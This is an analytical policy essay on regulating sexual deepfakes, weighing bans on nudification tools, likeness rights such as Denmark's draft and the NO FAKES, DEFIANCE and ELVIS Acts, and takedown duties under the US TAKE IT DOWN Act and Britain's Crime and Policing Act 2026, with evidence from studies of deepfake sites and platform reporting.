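A ban could survive in court and still protect few people if users went elsewhere. Minnesota enforced its law for only two months, and the European prohibition began to apply on 2 December 2026, so there are no useful figures on either yet. The closest evidence comes from spring 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April. A week later, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes shut down after a service provider withdrew its service.

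Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied activity on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they built a "synthetic control" for each site, a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic categories. They chose the mix because it closely followed activity in the deepfake category before the events. If deepfake activity later rises above the mix, the difference is the estimated effect.

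On all three sites, deepfake activity matched or exceeded the estimate. People posted and requested more of these images, the increases lasted, and some sites gained new contributors. The researchers found no sign that the sites were removing anything. The closed site was also smaller than its reputation suggests, with 1,880 contributors who had posted images or videos, compared with 12,151 and 10,160 in the relevant categories of two of the other sites.

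Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity without reducing it overall. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because they measured only sites that could gain from the closure. If the closed site had carried 1,000 posts a week and the other three had gained 600 between them, the total would still have fallen by 400.

Better generators could also explain part of the increase, which began on one site before the vote and the closure. Comparing deepfakes with other kinds of pornography doesn't control for this, since better generators increase only the number of deepfakes. On another site, one category includes everything users made with AI, whether or not it shows a real person.

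The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that passing a law and losing one site will suppress these images. It is much weaker evidence about an enforced ban on the tools, because the Act did not yet require platforms to remove reported images during those months, and neither event stopped anyone from using a generator.

The same community had moved before. Ding and colleagues describe how Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, after members had put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Many members then moved to the site that closed in 2025. Ding and colleagues' map of eleven kinds of technology helps to explain why this keeps happening. When a forum loses its host, the models and training data remain available, as do the search engines that lead people to the forum and the companies that process its payments.

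That dependence is also a weakness. The site survived years of criticism but closed when one provider withdrew an essential service. But pressure on suppliers doesn't always work so well. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research showing that payment restrictions had a limited deterrent effect because platforms and creators turned to other sources of income, including cryptocurrency.

An anonymous site can ignore Minnesota's law more easily than a large company with known owners and a great deal of money. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported changes to the chatbot in the state before the September ruling. A ban would therefore probably remove the easiest tools and leave the obscure ones. This could stop people who use such software only because it is convenient, but nobody knows how many of them would look for another tool instead.

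### Evasion under a consent-centred rule

Evasion doesn't favor a consent requirement over a ban, because a site owner who ignores a ban will also ignore a duty to check consent, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home evades both.

A ban is easier for other businesses to apply, because an app store or payment company can refuse every nudification service without investigating any of them. Under a consent-centred rule, each service can claim that its customers have permission, and the payment company has to check whether that is true. Half of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues examined mentioned consent, which shows how easily a site can make the claim.

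A ban leaves willing adults with no lawful service, and some of them will use an unlawful one. They would then be giving intimate pictures to people who already break the law and would be hard to sue after a leak. A lawful service with a proper consent check would keep these adults away from unlawful sites and make it easier to recognise the sites' remaining customers as abusers.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

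On the invented figures for the face check, a ban would prevent 9,613 abusive images and 950,697 that people freely wanted, or about 99 wanted images for each abusive one. If one in ten genuine users were coerced instead of one in a hundred, the ratio would be about nine to one. A survey could estimate the rate of coercion, but people with different values could accept its results and still disagree about whether protecting one person justifies refusing 99 willing people, or nine.

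The ratio also depends on how many abusers could still get images elsewhere after a ban. If half of them did, while the willing users went without, the ban would prevent about 198 wanted images for each abusive one. Researchers could start to measure this in Minnesota, where the law took effect on 1 August and the appeals court suspended it two months later. If reports of new images fell in those months and rose again afterwards, while reports in neighbouring states stayed level, the ban probably worked. The study would have to use the date when someone made each image, because many victims learn of an image much later, and two months would still be a short period to study.

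Some people would reject the calculation altogether. A person who regards a sexual image of herself as her own business will object to a ban even at nine to one. Someone who thinks no company should sell a tool for undressing people in images may support a ban at a thousand to one, and may add that generated nudes are trivial to give up. Measurement also couldn't settle the dispute over images that the maker never shows to anyone.

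In court, though, both sides have relied on factual claims they could test. The Attorney General says the vast majority of nudified images are non-consensual, and xAI says many of Grok's images deserve constitutional protection. Neither has produced a count of the people who wanted these pictures made of them. xAI is best placed to supply some of the missing numbers, since it could examine what its users do after Grok refuses a request.

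## Should people control sexual uses of their likeness as a right they can license?

Most of the rules so far tell providers and users what they must not do. Legislators can also give each person a right over their likeness, meaning the face, body, voice or other features that make them recognisable. A woman could then sue over an image she never agreed to, or charge for one she accepts. This right also depends on consent, but consent that she can sell or leave in a will is very different from the consent the woman in case B gives her partner.

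### Property or privacy

The idea of likeness as property comes largely from American celebrity law. In 1953 a federal appeals court heard a dispute between two chewing gum companies. One had bought exclusive rights to use baseball players' photographs and wanted to stop the other from using pictures of the same players. The company could not rely on a right of privacy, because that right belonged to the players alone. The court held that a player also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it to a company. Many states now recognise this "right of publicity", and several treat it as property.

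Most of continental Europe instead bases control over a person's likeness on dignity and privacy. Alma Eggers explains in Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) that personality rights there let people stop others from using their image or voice but cannot be transferred. Sexual autonomy is another reason to keep these rights non-transferable, because someone who agrees to one sexual act can still refuse the next.

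| | Likeness as property | Likeness as part of privacy and sexual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can agree | The person, or whoever has bought or inherited the right | Only the person |
| What the agreement covers | Whatever the contract covers, perhaps in one clause among many | Particular images or uses |
| Changing her mind | As the contract allows, perhaps at a price | At any time, for future images |
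| After her death | Heirs can license her likeness | Relatives may object, but nobody can agree for her |
| Compensation for misuse | The price of a licence, or the profits | A sum for distress and exposure |

Suppose a swimwear model licenses her likeness to an agency "in all media", and the agency resells it to a service that generates sexual scenes. If her likeness is property and the contract is valid, she may have sold her right to object. On the privacy view, she agreed only to swimwear pictures, so the agency had no consent to sexual images that it could resell.

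A property right works better when the dispute is about money. Eggers points out that no established standards exist for valuing a misused face or voice, but a performer who normally earns $5,000 for a scene can claim at least that from a studio that generates one of her without permission. The same measure would give almost nothing to the woman in case D, whose likeness has no market price, and it would treat the acquaintance's offence as a failure to pay.

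Accepting money does not make sexual consent permanent, since sex workers charge for sex and can still stop. The two views differ over whether a buyer can acquire permission that lasts after the person refuses.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a likeness bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Earlier planned start dates were 31 March and 1 July. The terms below come from the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission before Stampe introduced the bill.

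Section 73a of that draft protects everyone, including foreigners, against publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance, voice or movements without their consent. Section 65a protects artists against imitations of their performances. Both rights last until 50 years after the person's death.

Under section 73a, the publisher has to prove consent, and the person can revoke it for future publications. But if she consented as part of a contract, revoking her consent does not end the contract, and what she owes depends on ordinary contract law. The performers' right is closer to property, because copyright rules on transfer and inheritance apply to it and organisations can license it collectively. The ministry ruled out collective licensing for the general right because people's features are so closely linked to their personality.

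The general right has gaps for sexual images. It covers an imitation only if people could confuse it with a real recording, and the draft's notes suggest that a clear label usually prevents that confusion. The acquaintance in case D might therefore avoid section 73a by writing "AI-generated" across the picture, though this would do little to spare the woman in it. The right also covers only publication, so it would not stop the man in case C from making his image or, to use an example from the notes, showing it at a private party.

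Denmark's Criminal Code covers much of what the right misses. It already imposes a fine or up to six months in prison on people who unjustifiably produce or disclose sexual material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance. Section 73a would add a civil claim that requires no proof of intent or impropriety. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it would also give people a clearer legal basis for demanding removal under the EU's Digital Services Act.

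This division of work supports the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz's objection that copyright, which traditionally helps people share creative work through licences and payment, is an odd basis for a law meant to stop sharing. His objection came up in a question to the minister in Denmark's parliament. France has separate offences for sexual deepfakes and for generated content that is neither obviously artificial nor labelled, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

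Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, defends the Danish bill on the principle that people should not lose control of their identities to cheap, convincing impersonation. That is a good reason to give everyone a right against imitation, but people can have that control without being able to sell it.

### Two American bills and a state law

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared the bill on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). In the version introduced in 2025, a living person can license the right but not sell it outright. A licence must be signed, include a reasonably specific description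 of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years.

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, treats sexual forgeries as abuse. It would let a person sue anyone who made, shared or solicited a realistic sexual forgery of them without their consent. They could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Courts would therefore not have to put a price on a private person's likeness.

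Of the three laws, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, treats likeness most fully as property. It lets people sell the right to their name, photograph, voice or likeness outright.

| Law | Who may sue | Heirs and companies | Satire and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's draft, general right | The person imitated | Lasts 50 years after death, but section 73a does not specify who enforces it then | Satire is exempt unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation. News may show an imitation where necessary |
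| NO FAKES Act, 2025 version | The person, their heirs, or a company that controls the right | Heirs can hold and license it for up to 70 years. Record companies can sue for their artists | Both are exempt, except in sexually explicit replicas |
| DEFIANCE Act | The person depicted | A relative or the estate can bring a dead person's claim. There is no right for a company to buy | The law it amends exempts matters of public concern, with no separate rule for satire |
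| ELVIS Act | The person, their heirs or buyers, or an artist's record company | Anyone can buy or inherit it. It lasts at least ten years after death | Both are exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them |

The legal basis for the right affects what heirs can do with it. NO FAKES and the ELVIS Act let heirs license a dead actress's likeness and make no exception for sexual uses, so her estate could authorise sexual scenes that she had refused all her life. Heirs have a good claim to the income from her advertisements and a reason to stop people from degrading her. But they cannot know what she would have accepted sexually, and they might profit from guessing wrongly. The right should therefore let heirs block sexual images of her, but let them authorise such images only if she left written permission.

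### Models trained on one person

A licence for a single picture is easy to describe, but an add-on model of one person can produce any number of them.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) analysed the public descriptions of models on two large hosting sites and found the almost 35,000 deepfake variants mentioned earlier. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. About 20 pictures can be enough to train such a variant, so an ordinary social media account may supply all the material.

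The study counted model files and downloads, not the pictures people made with them. Many descriptions indicated that the model was for intimate images, but some users may have wanted ordinary portraits, and one person can download a file many times. The site that hosted most of the models banned models of real people in May 2025, so the figures describe what was available before then. Files already downloaded still work, though. Ding and colleagues also report that people are now fine-tuning open-weight video models in the same way.

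The law could require consent to train such a model, or only to make an image with it. Requiring consent only for images has some advantages. Training by itself exposes nobody, and a man who trains a model of his late father to restore damaged family photos harms no one. A training rule would also be hard to enforce on home computers. If it covered general-purpose generators, developers would have to get consent from millions of people who appear in their data.

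A model of one person is different because its maker has chosen that person and usually knows her name, so he can ask for her consent in one message. Once he publishes the file, she would have to find and sue each user separately. The average model in the study had about 430 downloads, so one request before publication could replace hundreds of later disputes.

Requiring consent only for models with a sexual purpose would not work well. A user can combine an add-on that supplies a woman's face with a larger model that supplies the sexual content, so a file labelled "portraits" may be just as dangerous as one labelled "nudes". A better rule would require consent to publish or sell any realistic model of an identifiable living person, or to train one privately for intimate images. The man restoring his family photos could continue, and satirists could train a model of a politician and publish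 the pictures as long as they did not share the model.

Likeness laws and proposals differ on whether they cover the tools used to make imitations. Denmark's draft covers imitations that someone makes available to the public, and a model file is not obviously an imitation. The ELVIS Act goes further and covers distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness without authorisation. The 2025 version of NO FAKES has a similar rule for products designed to replicate a specifically identified individual. These two rules focus on the supply of tools, where regulation can do the most good.

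### A performer and her digital double

Suppose Marta, an adult performer, accepts $24,000 to let a studio train a model of her and generate scenes she never films for two years. There is a practical limit to how many scenes she could film in a month, but the studio could generate far more. Without a cap, it could release 500 scenes for the same fee, and she would have to compete with them for work.

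The contract should therefore limit the number of scenes and pay her for each one beyond a minimum. It should list the acts she accepts, let her see each scene before release, and require a new agreement for any new kind of scene. The AI model should stay on the studio's computers, because she could never recall a copy that customers had downloaded. The studio should have no right to sublicense it. The licence should end if the studio fails or someone buys it, because she could otherwise end up working for an owner she had never met.

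The contract should also forbid any training on her pictures or films outside the licence. A promise to delete "the model" is not enough, because the studio probably owns the copyright in her old films and could use them to train a second double after deleting the first.

Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce some vague contract clauses on digital replicas. A clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it does not describe the uses with reasonable specificity and neither a lawyer nor a union represented her. A vague clause can still bind her if she had a lawyer. For sexual scenes, the law should require the description in every case, because she can have a lawyer and still not know what the studio will generate.

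After 15 months, Marta leaves the trade to become a nurse. If likeness is ordinary property, the studio can keep generating scenes for the rest of the two years. Unlike an old film, each new release would suggest to her colleagues that she was still performing. Treating sexual consent as personal would require the studio to stop making new scenes as soon as she withdraws it.

The remaining dispute is over how much she owes the studio if she withdraws. The studio can fairly reclaim the $9,000 it paid for the nine months it will not get. But if it could also claim lost profits of $10,000 a month, she would owe another $90,000, almost four times her whole fee, and few people in her position could afford to withdraw. The law should cap what she owes at the unearned part of her fee. Studios would probably respond with smaller advances and monthly payments, which would make the work less attractive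 to performers who need money at once. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than making people buy back control of their own sexual image.

Scenes the studio has already released are a harder case. The studio made them with her permission and may have spent heavily on them, and performers who leave the trade generally cannot withdraw films they made lawfully. A reasonable contract would let the studio sell existing scenes for another six months, then require it to remove them from its site. Customers would still have their copies, and she should know that before she signs.

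### Biography, parody and lookalikes

Broad likeness rights can give powerful people a veto over how others portray them. Under section 73a, a documentary maker who recreated a dead politician's voice could need permission for 50 years after the politician's death. The exceptions cover satire, criticism and news but not biography in general. A clear label would probably solve this, though it would also have to appear in any clips people later cut from the film.

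Satire depends on a vaguer exception. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", the word that decides when satire loses its protection. A member of the Danish parliament raised this with the minister. B.T. reports that Stampe expects courts to draw the line and accepts that this will be difficult. Someone had turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found this very intrusive even if it ended with the word "satire". Her reaction is understandable, but a politician's discomfort is a poor test of what satirists may publish.

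A rule confined to realistic sexual depictions avoids much of this. A biographer can still describe an affair in words, a film-maker can cast actors, and a satirist can draw a president naked without making a picture that people might mistake for a leaked photo. The 2025 version of NO FAKES takes a similar approach, since its exceptions for satire, biography and news do not apply when a replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Similarly, the notes to the parody exception in Danish copyright law give pornographic use of a work as a case in which the author's interests may prevail.

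The narrower rule still has drawbacks. A museum might want to show a realistic fake that someone used in a political smear, and a journalist investigating abuse might need to reproduce part of one. Both could usually obscure the intimate parts and keep most of the public value. But the rule would suppress some satire that does little harm and depends on nudity to make its political point, such as a realistic picture of a naked dictator. A legislature could accept that loss or let courts excuse such images case by case, though case-by-case decisions would bring back some of the uncertainty.

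Lookalikes remain a problem even under the narrower rule. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an advertisement with a woman who resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Suppose a performer who looks very like a famous actress licenses her own digital double. If the actress could forbid every scene in which viewers might mistake the double for her, she would control how another woman uses her own face. The performer should be free to license her likeness, but the studio should not use the actress's name, copy her best-known costume or otherwise present the double as the actress. Some viewers would still be mistaken, but a stricter rule would make a woman's right to her own body depend on whom she resembles.

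## How should takedown rules treat consent?

The woman in case D could use a right over her likeness to sue the acquaintance who posted a sexual picture of her, but a lawsuit can take months, and she will probably want the picture offline first. A takedown rule lets her demand that the platform remove it, even if she doesn't know who posted it.

Consent is easier to apply in a takedown rule than in a rule for generators. The platform can't tell from a picture whether the person depicted agreed to it, but that person knows and is the one who makes the report. People who agreed to their pictures don't have to register or prove anything, because a picture stays online unless they report it. A consent-centred rule for generators has to treat silence as refusal instead.

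Platforms can handle sexual images of children more simply than those of adults, because any sexual image of a child is unlawful wherever it appears. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, point out that non-consensual images of adults usually appear on the same site as consensual ones. X, for example, allows adult nudity if the people shown agreed to it. Unless a platform bans all nudity, it needs someone to tell it which pictures are abusive.

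A woman can't report a picture she doesn't know about, so a takedown rule that relies on reports can miss some pictures. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* considers letting people other than victims and their representatives report images, but acknowledges that malicious users might make this impractical.

### From report to removal in the United States

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing non-consensual intimate images. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, as well as any that regularly publish such images. It exempts email and broadband providers, and sites that mainly publish material they select themselves, such as a newspaper site with a comment section.

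The woman in case D must send the platform a written request with her signature, which can be electronic. She must identify the picture, say where the platform can find it, and give her contact details. She must also state briefly that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, and include any relevant information about that. Someone she authorises can do this for her. The Act doesn't require her to send an identity document, name the man or explain how he made the picture.

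The platform then has 48 hours both to remove the picture and to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as reasonable efforts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and can seek $53,088 per violation. In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms to accept reports from people without an account, give each request a number, and tell the person whether they removed the picture and, if not, why. The FTC therefore assumes that a platform may sometimes refuse a request.

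A platform has little reason to question a removal request, because the Take It Down Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith and the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to dispute the removal (a counter-notice) and sets no penalty for a knowingly false request.

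The removal duty is also broader than the Act's criminal offences. Publishing a synthetic intimate image of an adult is punishable by up to two years in prison, but only if she did not consent, the picture shows nothing she had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, it is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. The offence for real images replaces the consent condition with a requirement that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Removal requires only that the image is intimate, she is identifiable in it and someone published it without her consent. A woman photographed at a naked protest could therefore demand removal of a picture that was legal to post.

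A survivor quoted in Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026) urged legislators to "shift toward consent as the focus, not whether it's deepfakes or not". The Act's removal rules come closer to this than its criminal offences do. But the removal rules apply only to images showing uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, so they would not cover many of the edits Grok's users requested, such as the bunny costumes.

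### The British duty

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also sets a 48-hour limit. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the duty covers search engines as well as services where users share content. If a website ignores requests to remove a picture, a search engine can't delete it but can stop people from finding it there.

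The British act also provides for a register of intimate images. According to the government's factsheet on the act, the register will give internet companies information about non-consensual images, and ministers must designate an organisation to run it, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline. After an evaluation, ministers could require companies to share their image fingerprints with the register. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers could also require companies to take down images on the register and stop users from encountering them.

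| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Platforms that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images | User-to-user services and search engines |
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours after a report |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Ministers can add duties based on the register |
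| Enforcement | Civil penalties of $53,088 per violation | A crime to defy the regulator Ofcom's formal decision, and powers to introduce penalties of up to £3 million |
| Start | 19 May 2026 | The Act passed on 29 April 2026, but neither the government's factsheet nor Osborne Clarke gives a start date for the duty |

Parts of the British act are in force, including the generator offence, which began in June. The register will take longer because ministers must choose who runs it and make further regulations before companies have to share fingerprints.

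Platforms can remove only the copies they host. Under the British act, a court that convicts the man can make an image deletion order covering the files on his own devices. If the court could make the order but decides not to, it has to give reasons. The order would help the woman in case D if the police catch him, but not someone who has merely changed her mind about pictures her partner made lawfully.

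### What happened when people reported images

American platforms had no comparable duty before the Act, and an experiment on X suggests that this made a large difference to removals. Li and colleagues used ten new accounts to post 50 AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women. They reported 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the other five accounts.

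The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If X normally removed one in seven pictures reported as non-consensual, the probability of its removing none of 25 would be about 2%. The true probability is somewhat higher, because each group came from only five accounts and X may have treated pictures from the same account alike. A moderator might have guessed that the women were not real, but that doesn't explain why X never responded to the reports. X was clearly able to remove pictures quickly, since it did so when federal law gave it a reason to.

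Copyright is a poor substitute for a removal right. The person who takes a photo normally owns the copyright, so a woman can use it to remove her own selfie but not a picture her ex-partner took. If an acquaintance generated the picture, she may hold no copyright in it. She also has to provide her full name and address to make a claim.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American victims about reporting images to platforms. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the audit. To report the abusive material, victims had to look at it again and fit what had happened into narrow categories on a form. Platforms often rejected complaints as illegitimate, failed to act or penalised the person who complained. Many victims eventually left platforms they had relied on for safety and friendship.

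Li and colleagues call this "institutional betrayal", a term from psychology for the added harm an institution does when it fails someone who depends on it. The thirteen interviews can't show how common such treatment is, and they took place between April and August 2025, before the removal duty began. Some of this harm would remain even if every platform met the deadline, because victims may still have to look at the picture repeatedly to fill in the form. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper published in June 2026 by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, still described reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

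There is less evidence on how well platforms have complied since May. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. These checks matter because victims have to find a form before they can use it, but X already had a form in 2024, and having one doesn't guarantee that a platform removes images. Repeating the audit would be more informative because it would measure whether platforms remove anything.

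Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 20 May it sent warning letters to a dozen nudification websites that appeared to have no removal process. It told them it had "reason to believe" they were breaking the law, a step short of suing them. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was inviting victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit.

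A removal duty is poorly suited to nudification websites. If a site shows each picture only to the user who requested it, there may be nothing public to remove, and the woman pictured is unlikely to know that she should ask for its removal. The criminal part of the Act has had a more direct effect on some sites. According to Daily Security Review, the US Justice Department announced in June that it had seized the domains of two services with 340,000 registered users between them. This was the first enforcement action under the Act.

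Forums like those that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, which showed no sign of removing anything before the duty began, may simply ignore it.

### How hash matching finds copies

Once a platform has removed a picture, someone else may post it again. Hash matching can catch many of these copies without requiring the platform to keep the picture. Software turns the picture into a short string of numbers, called a hash, and adds the hash to a list. When a user uploads a picture, the software calculates its hash and compares it with the list. If there is a match, the platform can block the upload before anyone sees it or send it to a moderator.

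The simplest hashes match only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Platforms therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. A basic version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Saving the picture at a lower quality might change three of the 64 values, and a platform that accepts up to ten differences would still recognise it.

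Accepting more differences catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. If the answers for two unrelated pictures were random, ten or fewer would differ about once in 100 million comparisons, but 20 or fewer would differ about once in 540. Real systems usually use longer hashes, which make accidental matches rarer, but their operators still have to choose how much difference to accept. Li and colleagues note that edited copies can escape detection.

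Newly generated pictures are harder still. If the acquaintance in case D asks the software for another picture of the same woman, the pose, background and lighting may all change. To her it is the same abuse again, but each hash identifies only a particular picture, so the new one's hash isn't on any list. The new picture isn't a "known identical copy" under the American Act either, so she has to report it separately.

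If a man posted a new sexual picture of a woman every hour and she reported each one at once, a platform that always took the full 48 hours would meet every deadline and still have about 48 of the pictures online at any moment. Chatbots that publish their pictures as they generate them, as Grok does on X, make posting this often easier. The platform would protect her better by suspending his account or blocking further edits of her photos after the first valid report. It could also search every upload for her face, but that would require scanning everyone else's face and might block pictures she had agreed to.

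The American Act doesn't explicitly require platforms to block future uploads. The FTC only suggests that they consider hashing, and that they share hashes of adults' images with StopNCII, which passes them to participating companies. Sharing makes removal far more effective because a woman doesn't have to find and report the same picture on each participating site.

Sharing hashes between companies makes mistakes more serious. A hash contains no information about consent, and the same picture can be lawful on a performer's own page and abusive on a site that copied it without her permission. If someone falsely reports her publicity photo and 20 companies block it, she has to persuade all 20 or get the hash removed from the shared list. Adding a hash to that list should therefore require better evidence than removing an image from one site, and there should be a quick way to correct errors.

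### When consent is unclear

The American removal duty applies to a picture "published without the consent" of the person shown. Suppose a woman lets her partner post a topless picture of her in March, then withdraws her consent in October. The platform probably has no duty to remove his post, because she had consented when he published it. If a stranger copies the picture to another site in November, that is a new publication without her consent, and she can have the copy removed.

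A better rule would let her withdraw her consent to the original post too. Her partner would lose very little, and he would not be liable for posting the picture while she still agreed. For commercial films, a contract can set a fair period before removal, as in Marta's case.

A false report can do the most damage to people who make their living from sexual images. A performer's former partner could sign a request in her name and ask a platform to remove all her videos. The Act requires a signature but doesn't require the platform to check whose it is. The platform may also prefer losing a few lawful videos to risking a fine. Li and colleagues report that after two 2018 American laws made platforms liable for facilitating sex trafficking, many platforms banned or severely restricted content about consensual sex work.

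A platform that has already verified the performer can protect her more easily by asking through her account whether she sent the request, and keeping the videos online if she did not. This is a good use for the consent records discussed earlier, because she has already chosen to identify herself to the platform. British ministers must report to Parliament by the end of April 2027 on how platforms verify the age and consent of people in pornography, and such checks could make false reports easier to detect. A penalty for false reports would also help, but it should apply only to people who knew that what they wrote was untrue. Otherwise, a frightened victim might not report a picture she was unsure about.

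People can disagree in good faith about who appears in a video. A woman may report a video that she believes is a deepfake of her, when the performer is actually someone who looks like her. If the post carries the first woman's name, the platform can remove that post without adding the video's hash to any list. This removes the misidentification and leaves the performer's own copy online.

A face swap can combine two women in one picture. The Act covers anyone who appears "in whole or in part" and whom people can recognise by her face or another feature, such as a birthmark. The woman whose face appears can clearly ask for removal. The performer whose body appears could also ask if she has a distinctive tattoo, but she has no claim if nothing about her body identifies her.

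The same principle applies when a real video shows two people and only one agreed to its publication. Each identifiable person has their own right to removal under the Act, so one person's consent can't override the other's refusal. This is the right result, because the person who refused can't remove themselves from the video, and the person who agreed can still post pictures of themselves alone. The criminal offences are less clear, because they exempt a person who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". A man who posted a video of himself having sex with his former partner might argue that he had committed no federal offence, although the platform would still have to remove the video when she asked.

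### Her word or proof

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American digital rights groups, criticised the removal provisions before Congress passed the Act. They warned that 48 hours is often too short to establish whether a picture is unlawful, especially for a small company, and that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe. They also objected to the lack of safeguards against bad-faith requests. They were also concerned that the Act exempts email but not encrypted messages, which a service can't inspect without weakening the encryption.

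Groups that campaign for victims mostly answer that delay does more harm than mistaken removal. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* welcomes the 48-hour limit and urges strong enforcement. A platform can restore a lawful picture later, but it can't make strangers delete copies they saved while it was checking a victim's story. This is a strong argument for speed, though NCOSE opposes pornography in general and has less reason than a performer to worry about removing too much. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American victims' group that had campaigned for years for a federal offence, welcomed the criminal provisions but warned that people could misuse the removal process.

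An invented example shows what each side is worried about. A platform receives 10,000 removal requests, 9,500 genuine and 500 false. If it takes every requester's word, it removes all the pictures, including those in the false requests. If it demands proof, it rejects 90% of the false requests, but 40% of the genuine victims can't or don't want to supply it. A third option is to remove every picture at once and review the decision if the poster objects. Posters object to 300 of the 500 wrongful removals, and the platform restores 270 of those pictures. People who posted abusive pictures object 950 times, and the platform wrongly accepts 95 of those objections.

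| Rule | Abusive pictures online | Lawful pictures offline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove on the person's word | 0 | 500 |
| Demand proof first | 3,800 | 50 |
| Remove first, then review objections | 95 | 230 |

Demanding proof keeps 450 lawful pictures online but also leaves up 3,800 abusive ones. It would make fewer total mistakes than not demanding it only if more than about 31% of requests were false. If leaving an abusive picture online is five times as bad as removing a lawful one, the threshold rises to about 69%. Platforms could publish the share of requests that turn out to be false, which would show whether the real share is close to either threshold.

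The example also leaves out that proof is harder for some people than for others. A woman can show that she is the person in the picture by sending an identity document and a photo of her face, but she can't easily prove that she never said yes. She would also have to trust the document and photo to a company that is already hosting a sexual picture of her. The person who posted the picture can produce evidence more easily, since someone who had permission can often show a message or a contract.

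The best of these rules is therefore to remove the picture first and let the person who posted it object afterwards. The American Act allows this but doesn't require platforms to let the poster object. Copyright law is a bad model for handling objections, because a platform that receives a counter-notice generally restores the material within a few weeks unless the copyright owner goes to court. With intimate images, that would let an abuser force his victim to choose between suing him and seeing the picture return. The platform should keep the picture offline until it has examined the poster's evidence and given the person depicted a chance to answer, without telling the poster where she lives or how to contact her.

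Small platforms may not have anyone qualified to make such decisions. The British act offers a possible solution by letting ministers designate "trusted flaggers" to report images and help companies decide what counts as intimate. A helpline in this role could talk to a victim once, check what it reasonably can, and send the same request to every site that hosts the picture. But the victim should still be able to report it herself, because a helpline with a long queue could take longer than the 48 hours the law allows the platform.
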